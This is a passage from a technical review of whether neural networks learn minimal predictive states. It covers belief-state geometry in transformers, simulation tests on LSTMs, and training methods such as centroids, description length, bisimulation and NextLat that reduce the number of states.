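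If a random process is simple enough, one can calculate exactly what an optimal predictor must keep from each history, then look for that information inside a trained network. Researchers have found it in both transformers and recurrent networks, usually in a form that a linear map can extract. They have much less evidence on whether the networks also keep information that prediction doesn't need.

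### The smallest summary that loses nothing

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive information. A summary gives only one prediction per group of histories, so, as with Nerode classes, if a group contains histories from two causal states, the prediction must be wrong for some of them. Every lossless summary is therefore what *What Is a Macrostate?* calls a *refinement* of the causal states, meaning that it can split a causal state but cannot combine two, except on a set of histories with total probability zero.

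Each causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so the causal states form a machine, the *ε-machine*. A machine with this property is called *unifilar*, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the ε-machine as the unique minimal unifilar machine for the process. A machine that isn't unifilar can sometimes generate the same process with fewer states, but an observer of its symbols can't always tell which state the machine is in.

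### Updating a belief by hand

A *hidden Markov model* generates symbols by moving at random between states that the observer can't see, called generator states here to distinguish them from the hidden state of a recurrent network. An observer who knows the model can calculate the probability of each generator state from the symbols so far. This probability distribution is the *belief state*.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its generator cycles through three states in order: Z, which always emits 0; O, which always emits 1; and R, which emits either with equal probability.

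To update the belief, the observer multiplies the probability of each generator state by its probability of emitting the symbol just seen, moves the result to the next state, and rescales so that the total is 1. In matrix form, η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η is the old belief as a row vector, **1** is a column of ones, and each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. If all three states are equally likely at the start, the history 101 gives these beliefs:

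| History | Z | O | R | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first 1, for instance, came from either O, which always emits 1, or R, which emits 1 half the time. O is therefore twice as likely to have emitted it. The generator then moved from O to R or from R to Z, so it is now twice as likely to be in R as in Z.

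The histories 10 and 101 give the same probabilities for the next symbol but belong to different causal states. If a 0 follows 10, the generator is in O and the next symbol must be 1. If a 0 follows 101, the generator is in Z and the next symbol must be 0. A predictor that merged the two histories would still give the right probabilities for the next symbol but would make mistakes on the symbol after it.

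This process has seven belief states. In three of them, the predictor is certain of the generator's state, and once it reaches one of these, it cycles through the three forever. It passes through the other four only before it has determined the generator's state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the first three *recurrent* and the other four *transient*.

### Three generator states, infinitely many beliefs

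In other processes, such as Mess3, the observer never becomes certain of the generator's state. Mess3 has three states, A, B and C. In the version Shai and colleagues used, the generator stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

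The move turns each probability p in the belief into 0.05 + 0.85p. If the next symbol is A, the observer multiplies the probability of state A by 0.85 and the other two by 0.075, then rescales. Starting from equal probabilities, this gives:

| History | State A | State B | State C | Probability that the next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
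| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| AAA | 0.988 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.765 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |

Each additional A raises the probability that the process is in state A, which approaches a limit of about 0.989 but never reaches it. The probability that the next symbol is A also rises, so no two of the histories A, AA, AAA and so on are equivalent. An optimal predictor of this process therefore needs infinitely many states, although three are enough to generate it.

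The number of states is therefore not a useful measure of size here, but dimension still is. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and two numbers are enough to specify it. The probability of any continuation is a linear function of the belief, as in the weighted automata discussed earlier.

Belief states correspond to causal states only if the generator has no redundant states. If it had two copies of state A that behaved identically, for example, beliefs that divided the probability differently between the copies would give the same predictions. Some authors also use the term "belief state" more loosely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which trains networks to form belief states directly, applies it to any summary that is sufficient for prediction, so even the complete history would qualify.

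### The fractal in the residual stream

The Mess3 beliefs for all histories form a fractal. Each symbol maps the triangle of beliefs into a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, and the next symbol does the same to the result, so the pattern contains smaller versions of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences of up to 10 symbols. They recorded its residual stream vectors for every possible input and fitted a linear map from these vectors to the correct beliefs. In the final layer, the map recovered the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

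A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce a desired picture, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and found a similar error on the other 80 per cent. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong histories, which leaves the target fractal unchanged, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fit improved gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

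These controls show that the network contains the belief, but an accurate network would almost have to contain it. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. The next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the belief completely, and the final layer must contain enough information to produce them. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that the belief is *linearly* readable, because the network computes its probabilities from the final layer through a nonlinear function. So the Mess3 result is mainly evidence about the form of the representation.

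### Keeping more than the next symbol needs

The second process in the study, *Random–Random–XOR*, is a better test of what the network keeps. It generates bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The generator has five states, and an optimal predictor has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. For example, if the observer knows that the latest bit began a new group, the next bit is a fair coin flip whether that bit was 0 or 1. The difference matters only when the network has to predict the third bit.

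A linear map recovered the 36 belief states from the vectors of all the network's layers joined together. Shai and colleagues also measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. These closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between the correct next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented more than it needed to predict the next symbol, even though it was trained on that task.

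However, the map failed for every layer taken alone, including the final one. The failure at the final layer makes sense because no later position uses that layer's vector. The vector only has to produce the next prediction, so the network can drop any distinction that the prediction doesn't need. Earlier layers also have to supply information to later positions.

Even there, a transformer need not store the belief at each position, since later positions can attend to the original symbols. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that optimal performance requires the belief to be present across the layers at each position. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training thus tends to produce linear representations of beliefs, though the task does not require them. The evidence here is also somewhat weaker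 than for Mess3, because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs. But the fit again improved as the network's loss fell.

Later studies have moved towards more realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model learns from documents written by a "teacher" model whose output follows a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map could recover beliefs about this variable from the language model's residual stream, though they were noisier than those of an optimal observer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses predictors limited to the last k symbols as baselines, because a language model might predict the next symbol well from recent ones without tracking a belief state.

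### How attention approximates the update

The exact update uses the previous belief at every step, which a transformer with a few layers can't do for a long sequence. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead on Mess3. Its attention head treats each earlier symbol as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the corrections:

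constrained belief = π + Σₛ (belief from symbol s alone, carried forward to now − π),

where π is the belief before any symbols. Old evidence counts for less because the generator may have moved since. If the generator moves to each other state with probability x, each step multiplies a symbol's correction by 1 − 3x. The network's attention weights closely followed this rule. With x = 0.15, for example, each position further back has 0.55 times the weight of the one after it.

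The sum differs from the true belief because it ignores interactions between the symbols. In the version of Mess3 worked through above, a single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.850, a correction of 0.517. This correction shrinks to 0.439 one step later. For the history AA, the formula gives 0.333 + 0.439 + 0.517 = 1.289, which exceeds 1 and so can't be a probability. The true belief is 0.975. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors after attention form a different fractal from the beliefs, and that the fractal of the beliefs appears only after the MLP.

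The network thus computes the minimal information through an intermediate quantity, much as transformers on automaton tasks do. This quantity is roughly a weighted average of three vectors, one per symbol, so it needs only about two dimensions, as many as the belief itself. It is therefore not obviously redundant, unlike a count of ones.

### Processes without a finite generator

Some processes have a compact description even though no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate them. A *generalised* hidden Markov model can describe them with a vector whose entries need not be probabilities. It updates the vector with one matrix per symbol, and only the probabilities it assigns to sequences have to be valid. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested networks on two such processes. *Bloch Walk* needs infinitely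 many classical states, but a single quantum bit can generate it, and its belief states lie in a two-dimensional slice of the space of quantum states. No finite quantum system can generate *Moon*, but it still has a finite-dimensional vector description.

Transformers and LSTMs trained on these processes represented the compact beliefs linearly. The fits had lower errors than fits to the beliefs of a classical model that uses only the last three symbols, and much lower errors than fits to untrained networks. The networks involve no quantum physics. Their activations are vectors of real numbers, which can represent these beliefs as easily as classical ones. The minimal size here is the smallest dimension of a linear machine, as in the theory of linear recurrent networks, rather than a number of discrete states.

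"Compact" here describes the beliefs, which are the target of the fit. Riechers and colleagues read them from the activations of all layers together, and those activations have far more dimensions than the beliefs.

### What a linear fit leaves open

Like the Othello board probes, these fits don't show whether equivalent histories share a vector. In the Mess3 network, for example, the linear map uses two directions of the final residual stream and ignores any variation in the other 62.

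For example, in the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, the histories 010 and 011 are equivalent because the generator is certain to be in state Z after both. Their last symbols differ, and a linear fit to the beliefs would look the same whether or not the later layers removed that difference.

Mess3 is also poorly suited to detecting redundancy because different histories usually lead to different beliefs, so there may be few equivalent histories to compare. Random–Random–XOR is more suitable, since its many possible histories lead to only 36 distinct beliefs. One could measure how far apart the full vectors are for histories with the same belief, but Shai and colleagues report only how well the beliefs fit.

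The theory doesn't determine how a network should arrange its states either. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that an analysis of the ideal predictor doesn't predict how a network generalises to sequences outside its training data. That generalisation depends on which states the network represents similarly, as well as which histories it separates.

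### Counting the dimensions that networks use

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring the excess because they count all the dimensions the activations occupy. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. They turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes.

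The belief about each process has three components, so the joint belief about all five has 3⁵ = 243 components and varies in 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, one can instead store the five beliefs separately, with two dimensions each, and multiply them to recover the joint belief. This factored representation takes only 10 dimensions. In an untrained transformer, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. After training, 11 were enough, close to the 10 of the factored representation and far below the 135 that the joint one would need for the same percentage. The result also held for networks with 480 dimensions, which had enough room for the joint belief.

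Factoring reduces the dimension of the representation but not the number of belief states, since each joint belief corresponds to one set of separate beliefs. The factored representation can have fewer dimensions than the smallest *linear* machine because the network can multiply the separate beliefs together, which is a nonlinear operation, when it makes a prediction.

The preference for few dimensions can also lead a network to conflate histories that require different predictions. When the experimenters replaced some symbols with random ones, the beliefs about the five processes became correlated, and separate beliefs no longer contained everything needed for prediction. For example, one history might show that two hidden coins match, but not which side is up, while another shows nothing about them. Each coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads in both cases, so a factored representation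 treats the two histories alike. At every noise level, the transformers' representations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions. With a lot of noise, they later expanded and recovered the lost information, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to the factored representation.

Narrow recurrent networks also needed about 10 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance, but in wider ones the variance spread more gradually over further dimensions. In all these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so the experiment can't show whether the networks would keep information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

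Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the method to processes that influence each other, which they describe as interacting agents. With two agents, linear maps recovered the beliefs about each with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different history. The predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for the new combination, so the network uses these beliefs. The earlier work had not tested whether it does. The replacement did not work well for every process they tried.

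They also trained transformers on groups of two to five agents that pass messages in a circle. With five agents, the joint belief varies in 59,048 dimensions and the factored belief varies in 40. For groups of three or more, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance was within one of the factored prediction.

In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues found less compact representations. The exact beliefs for a pair of agents fit in 8 dimensions, but the transformers needed 16 on average for 95 per cent of the variance, and never fewer than 10. When one agent's outputs were hidden, the exact beliefs needed about 22 dimensions and the transformers used 27 on average. Some of the extra dimensions may hold information about the history that prediction doesn't need, or nonlinear functions of the beliefs that help the final layer produce its probabilities. These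 two possibilities can't be distinguished from the variance alone.

A close match would not rule out redundancy either. The omitted 5 per cent of variance could still identify every history, since a network can store a distinction in a very small difference. Ehrlich and colleagues also caution that measures of variance can't count features that share directions in activation space.

### Simulation in both directions

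By Goguen's theorem, every correct machine maps onto the minimal one. A map in the opposite direction that respects the transitions exists only if the first machine has no duplicate states, so looking for maps in both directions is a more complete test. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this with LSTMs in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

The LSTMs trained on episodes of 20 steps, each with a new hidden parameter. In one task, the network predicts flips of a coin whose bias changes from episode to episode. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the optimal predictor stores the number of heads plus one, α, and the number of tails plus one, β, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). It has the same state, (3, 2), after heads–tails–heads as after tails–heads–heads, and gives heads a probability of 3/5 in both cases. The trained LSTMs behaved almost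 exactly like the optimal agent in all ten prediction tasks and all four *bandit* tasks, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards.

To test whether one machine simulates another, Mikulik and colleagues fed both the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the states of one into states of the other. They checked whether the translated states matched the real ones and produced the right outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked very well, but states translated in the opposite direction often produced the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues believe that the LSTMs' summaries are sufficient but not minimal. They suspect that equivalent histories such as the two above lead to different states, and note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards a minimal representation.

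That may well be right, but the failure has another possible cause. Before translating, they reduced the LSTM's state from 64 or 512 dimensions to the number in the optimal agent's state, which is between two and four. To run the LSTM from a translated state, they set the other dimensions to their average values. After training, the dimensions they kept accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance, so the procedure discarded some of the state. If the discarded part affects the output, the translation will fail even if equivalent histories share exactly the same state.

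A successful translation *to* the optimal agent is weak evidence of learning, because in the bandit tasks the states of untrained LSTMs translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect": a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, so a decoder can recover the information the translation requires. Variance concentrated in a few dimensions is also weak evidence of learning in these networks, since in 10 of the 14 tasks the few leading dimensions accounted for less of the variance after training than before. Comparing an LSTM's full states after heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads would require neither translation nor dimensionality reduction.

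## Training methods that reduce the number of states

Mikulik and colleagues noted that nothing in their training explicitly rewarded a minimal representation. Other researchers have added such a reward or limited the states a network can have. Their methods also test whether ordinary training already gives minimal states, because if it does, the methods should change little.

In the most direct comparison, on the Manhattan taxi routes, adding a loss term cut the effective number of dimensions in a transformer's final vectors by two thirds, but made the transformer only slightly better at treating equivalent histories alike. Most of the other studies count states only in the modified networks, so they show how small a trained network's state machine can be, but not how much larger it would have been without the change.

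### A limited set of hidden states

An ordinary recurrent network can place its hidden state anywhere. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep it close to k learned vectors called *centroids*. At each step, the network computes a vector u in the usual way and gives each centroid sᵢ the weight

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ).

The new hidden state is the weighted average α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ of the k centroids. Lowering the temperature τ puts more weight on the best-matching centroid. In the limit of zero temperature, a network that passes only this hidden state from one step to the next is a finite automaton with at most k states.

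Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the centroids are −1 and 1, and two equivalent histories give u = 2 and u = 3. At τ = 1 the new hidden states are 0.964 and 0.995, and at τ = 0.5 they differ by less than 0.001. But the update pulls together any two vectors near the same centroid, whether or not their histories are equivalent. Equivalent histories near *different* centroids stay apart, and the loss has no penalty for extra centroids. With 50 centroids, a network could easily implement the four-state parity machine.

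Wang and Niepert trained ordinary GRUs with 100 units on the Tomita languages. For the five languages on which the GRU reached 100 per cent training accuracy within an hour, they also trained a GRU with 50 centroids. This regularised GRU used only the minimal number of states on all five. They report no state count for the ordinary GRUs, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The two languages they left out, Tomita 5 and 6, are the ones that require counting symbols modulo 2 or 3 over the whole string. These would have been a useful test because redundancy often appears in counting tasks.

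Zeng and colleagues trained networks with binary hidden vectors to deal with the unstable clusters they had found in 1993. Wang and Niepert report that these networks generalised better to longer strings. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that noise can also produce clusters. Noise favours networks that keep inequivalent histories well apart, since confusing them causes errors, but it does not favour merging duplicate states, because a network that slips from one duplicate to another still gives the right output.

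### Memory outside the hidden state

Wang and Niepert also tried LSTMs on balanced parentheses, a language with infinitely many Nerode classes, one for each number of open brackets and one for strings beyond repair. The networks trained on strings with at most five levels of nesting. Some had *peepholes*, connections that let the network consult its memory cell when deciding what to store or forget. These are the error rates after training on the larger of two datasets:

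| Test strings | LSTM | LSTM with 5 centroids | LSTM with 5 centroids and peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| depth 1–10, up to 100 symbols | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| depth 10–20, up to 100 symbols | 33.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Adding centroids alone made the network worse on shallow strings and only somewhat better on deeper ones. The table does not include an LSTM with peepholes but no centroids, but a similar experiment on palindromes tested one. In that experiment, the error on strings of up to 100 symbols was about 28 per cent with either peepholes or centroids alone and 10.5 per cent with both.

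The network with both changes mostly used two hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, whether it had 2 centroids or 50. It kept the number of open brackets in the memory cell, which the centroids don't restrict. The method therefore moved the count out of the hidden state without making the whole machine smaller. A later version of the work, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022), likewise describes the result as closer to an automaton with external memory than to a finite-state machine.

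### Lowering the limit step by step

Aichernig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, make the number of permitted states, k, part of the search. Their network carries forward only a vector s of k numbers that add up to 1, one for each state. The loss includes a small multiple of −log(max sᵢ), which falls as the network puts more weight on a single state. To extract the automaton, they round the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, so the network then has at most k states in the strict sense.

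The procedure starts with a limit k equal to the size of the prefix tree for the training data. It trains a network until the rounded version fits all the data, then extracts an automaton from the network and minimises it. The size of the minimised automaton becomes the new k, and the procedure trains a new network under this lower limit. It ends when the size stops falling.

The added term is zero whenever one entry of s is 1, whichever entry that is. It is therefore no larger for a network that uses 13 states with full certainty than for one that uses 5, although Aichernig and colleagues argue that it also favours few states. The lower limits and the minimisation step have to remove any redundant states that remain.

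Their tables show how much remained. For each Tomita language, they repeated the search ten times with new random strings:

| Language | Minimal states | Average initial limit | Searches where minimisation removed states | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 44 | 6 of 10 | 3 to 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 227 | 9 of 10 | 4 to 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 740 | 9 of 10 | 13 to 5 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 135 | 7 of 10 | 6 to 4 |
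| Tomita 5 | 4 | 135 | 4 of 10 | 5 to 4 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 70 | 5 of 10 | 5 to 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 135 | 4 of 10 | 6 to 5 |

These networks had room for hundreds of states but came close to the minimum. In 44 of 70 searches, they still had redundant states. A single extra state may be a second copy of the start state, because the start state's vector is set in advance and a network that never learns to return to it needs another state for the same class. A duplicate start state can't explain a reduction from 13 states to 5. All the networks were trained with the added term, so the counts don't show how many states the same architecture would use without it.

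The method also extracted models of three Bluetooth devices from records of their inputs and outputs. The true machine for one device has five states, but when Aichernig and colleagues first searched for it using data that L* had collected, nine of ten searches ended with six or seven states. The extra states were not redundant, since minimisation had not removed them. The larger machines fitted all the data but would behave differently from the device on some other input. Aichernig and colleagues then searched more thoroughly, training ten networks at each limit and keeping the smallest result, and seven of the eight searches that finished found the five-state machine.

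Reducing the number of states did not always produce the correct machine. In four searches on randomly generated Bluetooth data, the final machine had the correct number of states but the wrong transitions, because the data didn't cover all of the device's behaviour. The smallest machine that fits a dataset can merge histories that the task requires it to distinguish.

### Description length

Training can also penalise the description length of the whole network instead of limiting the number of states. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best network minimises the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the data using its predictions. A duplicate state adds bits to the network's description, so it increases the total unless it improves the predictions enough to save at least as many bits on the data.

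The usual training loss has only the second part, so on random data it can favour a redundant machine over the ideal one. A fair coin, for example, has a single causal state. In a record of 1,000 flips, heads might follow tails in 260 of 500 cases and follow heads in 240 of 500. A predictor with two states, one for each outcome of the last flip, can match these frequencies and encode the record in about 1.2 fewer bits than the correct one-state predictor. Its training loss is lower, even though its two states represent equivalent histories and its probabilities are slightly wrong. Describing the second state would take more than 1.2 bits, so the one-state predictor has the shorter total description length.

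*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) shows that, for a simple formal language, the theoretically correct network is not an optimum of the usual objectives. This remains true with an L1 or L2 penalty on the size of the weights, with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with early stopping. The correct network is an optimum when the objective is description length.

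In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started training from perfect networks. With L1, L2 or no penalty, training moved the networks away from the perfect solution, while description length selected it over approximations. This is stronger evidence against these objectives than a failure to find the solution from a random start, which might only mean that the search was hard. L1 and L2 may fail because they penalize large weights, which a network often needs to keep its states sharply separated.

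Both results are about whether the network is correct, not whether it is redundant. The network with the shortest description also may not have the fewest states. For example, a network that counts by adding 1 to a number is short to describe but has a new state for every count. Gradient descent also can't minimise a number of bits directly, because that number changes in jumps. The results are therefore better evidence of what the usual loss favours than of what gradient descent would do with a better loss.

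### Discrete versions of trained policies

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* chooses actions from observations in order to collect rewards. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul and colleagues (2018) make a trained recurrent policy discrete by turning it into a Moore machine. They train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the policy's hidden vectors. Each unit in the compressed version can only be −1, 0 or 1. They insert the autoencoder into the policy's recurrent loop and do the same for the observations.

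The discrete policy often performed very close to the original immediately after the insertion, so the original policies didn't depend much on fine differences between hidden vectors. When performance does fall, further training can help. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes training the discrete policy to imitate the original.

This is weak evidence of a small machine, because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) notes that B three-valued units give 3^B codes in its version of the method. Three units therefore allow 27 states, and 64 units allow more than 10³⁰. One can minimise the machine afterwards, but its size before minimisation depends on the autoencoder as well as the policy. If minimisation removes many states,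 the autoencoder may have split a compact cluster of hidden vectors into several codes.

The autoencoder can also remove the wrong distinctions, because it learns to reconstruct the hidden vector rather than preserve the policy's future actions. In the earlier example, where a parity machine stores the parity at ±1 and the last symbol at ±5, a code with too few values would keep the last symbol and lose the parity.

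### States with equal rewards and dynamics

Other methods in reinforcement learning train a network to give equivalent states similar representations. Two states are *bisimilar* if each action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are also bisimilar. When transitions are deterministic and rewards count as outputs, two states are bisimilar exactly when they have identical futures in Nerode's sense. A *bisimulation metric* turns this definition into a distance, which is zero between bisimilar states. It adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the possible next states.

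*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder so that the distances between its vectors match this metric. This loss directly pulls equivalent states together, whereas centroids and description length affect duplicates only indirectly. The aim is to discard details that don't matter for control, such as the background in a camera image. An encoder that has to reconstruct the image can't discard them.

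In practice, the loss can leave redundant states. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that the loss does not guarantee the *maximal* bisimulation. Any grouping of states that is consistent with the rewards and transitions is a bisimulation, even one that puts every state in its own group. Only the maximal bisimulation, which merges as many states as possible, corresponds to the minimal machine. The training objective also includes a model that predicts the next state, which can lead the encoder to retain noise that persists from one step to the next.

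The same paper warns of the opposite error, merging too many states. The vectors mainly capture the features that affect the reward, so the encoder can drop information an agent needs for other tasks. For example, if a robot earns the same reward for carrying a red key or a blue one, and neither key affects its later rewards, the two states are equivalent and the loss merges them. This is correct for that task, but a later task with a red door would need the distinction. The method is therefore better suited to a known reward than to general pretraining.

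*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a world model that predicts the vector of the next observation instead of its pixels. It assumes that such vectors typically contain irrelevant features as well as those needed for control, so prediction alone has not made them minimal. Its metric averages over the actions of a particular policy, so it can merge two states that differ only in what happens after an action the policy never takes.

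### Predicting the next internal state

Training puts even less pressure on a transformer than on a recurrent network to form a compact state, because a transformer can access earlier symbols directly. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training a model to predict the next symbol, or several symbols ahead, does not guarantee that the vector entering the output layer is a belief state, in the looser sense of any summary sufficient for prediction. In the parity task with a question mark, for example, the vector before the question mark need not contain the parity.

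The Belief State Transformer trains two transformers together, one for the beginning of a sequence and one for an ending, on many pairs of beginnings and endings. With ideal training, the vector for the beginning becomes a belief state. In a test with language models of 1.3 billion parameters, the method nearly doubled the number of parameters in training and completed fewer than a third as many steps per second as ordinary training.

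*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses NextLat, a method that needs less computation. During training, a small extra network predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the next symbol. The loss includes the prediction error, so the transformer learns to produce vectors that are easy to predict from the previous vector and the new symbol. Another loss term penalizes differences between the next-symbol probabilities computed from the predicted and actual vectors. The transformer doesn't need the extra network after training.

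If both kinds of prediction are perfect, h must be a belief state. The output layer computes the probabilities of the next symbol from h. For each possible symbol, the extra network then gives the next vector, and the output layer uses that vector to compute the probabilities of the symbol after that. Repeating these steps gives the probability of every continuation, so two histories that differ in any of these probabilities can't have the same h.

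The theorem allows redundancy. A network that stored the entire history in h would also satisfy it, since the next history is the old one with a symbol added. The loss penalises only information that the extra network can't compute from the previous vector and the new symbol. The transformer can avoid the penalty either by dropping this information or by carrying it forward from the start.

Whether training removes redundant states is an empirical question. Researchers trained transformers on random walks through Manhattan and compared four training objectives. They measured compression with the test of Vafa and colleagues and calculated an *effective rank*, which would be 50 if the final vectors varied equally in 50 directions.

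| Training objective | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next symbol | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| several symbols ahead (MTP) | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| several symbols jointly (JTP) | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| next internal state (NextLat) | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

NextLat did best or equal best on every measure. It cut the effective rank of the states by two thirds without harming the routes, so ordinary training had probably not produced minimal states. But compression rose only from 0.65 to 0.71, which means that 29 per cent of the pairs of equivalent histories still failed the test. Part of that gain could also be chance, because the comparison gives no spread between training runs.

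The MTP result shows that effective rank is a poor measure of merging. MTP lowered the rank almost as much as NextLat but did not change compression. A transformer, like the one-number parity network, can fit any number of duplicate states into a few dimensions. The Belief State Transformer is missing from the table because training it would have taken too much compute, so there is no comparable measure of its compactness.

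### Compactness and generalisation

The Manhattan results don't show that merging equivalent histories makes a model generalise better. MTP and NextLat did equally well on detours despite different compression scores. JTP compressed only half as well as ordinary training but produced slightly more valid routes.

NextLat's gains on other tasks are also hard to attribute to fewer states. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1 per cent with ordinary training to 58.7 per cent with NextLat. MTP reached 57.3 per cent when both methods looked eight steps ahead. With a single step, NextLat led by 54.8 to 39.2 per cent. The researchers think that predicting a whole vector gives a richer training signal than predicting one symbol. This could improve accuracy even if no states merged.

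In an experiment with the even permutations of five objects, two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 symbols failed on longer ones, with or without NextLat. But NextLat's small extra network, which had learned from the transformer's vectors, was over 95 per cent accurate on sequences of 36 symbols when run by itself as a recurrent network. The vectors evidently supported a reusable update rule, and the transformer failed on longer sequences because it doesn't apply that rule step by step.

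There is some evidence that state-regularised networks generalise better beyond artificial languages. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs with peepholes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using only sequences of 10 words. On sequences of 200 words, adding centroids reduced the error from 30.1 to 26.2 per cent. When the networks trained on full reviews, the error fell only from 10.3 to 9.2 per cent. The networks also became easier to interpret, as one centroid attracted words such as "loved" and "definitely", and another attracted words such as "worst" and "terrible".

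Reducing the number of states can help only if some of them are redundant. After ordinary training, the networks that Michalenko and colleagues studied seemed to confuse groups of minimal states, and pressure to merge more states would probably have made them worse. Language models may have a milder version of this problem. After training on 100 billion tokens of web text, the best NextLat model averaged 59.2 per cent on multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, against 58.8 per cent for ordinary training. However, it was slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a perplexity of 10.88 against 10.52 (lower is better). Few histories in natural text are exactly equivalent, so a loss that favours compact states may also lead the model to discard information that helps to predict the next word.
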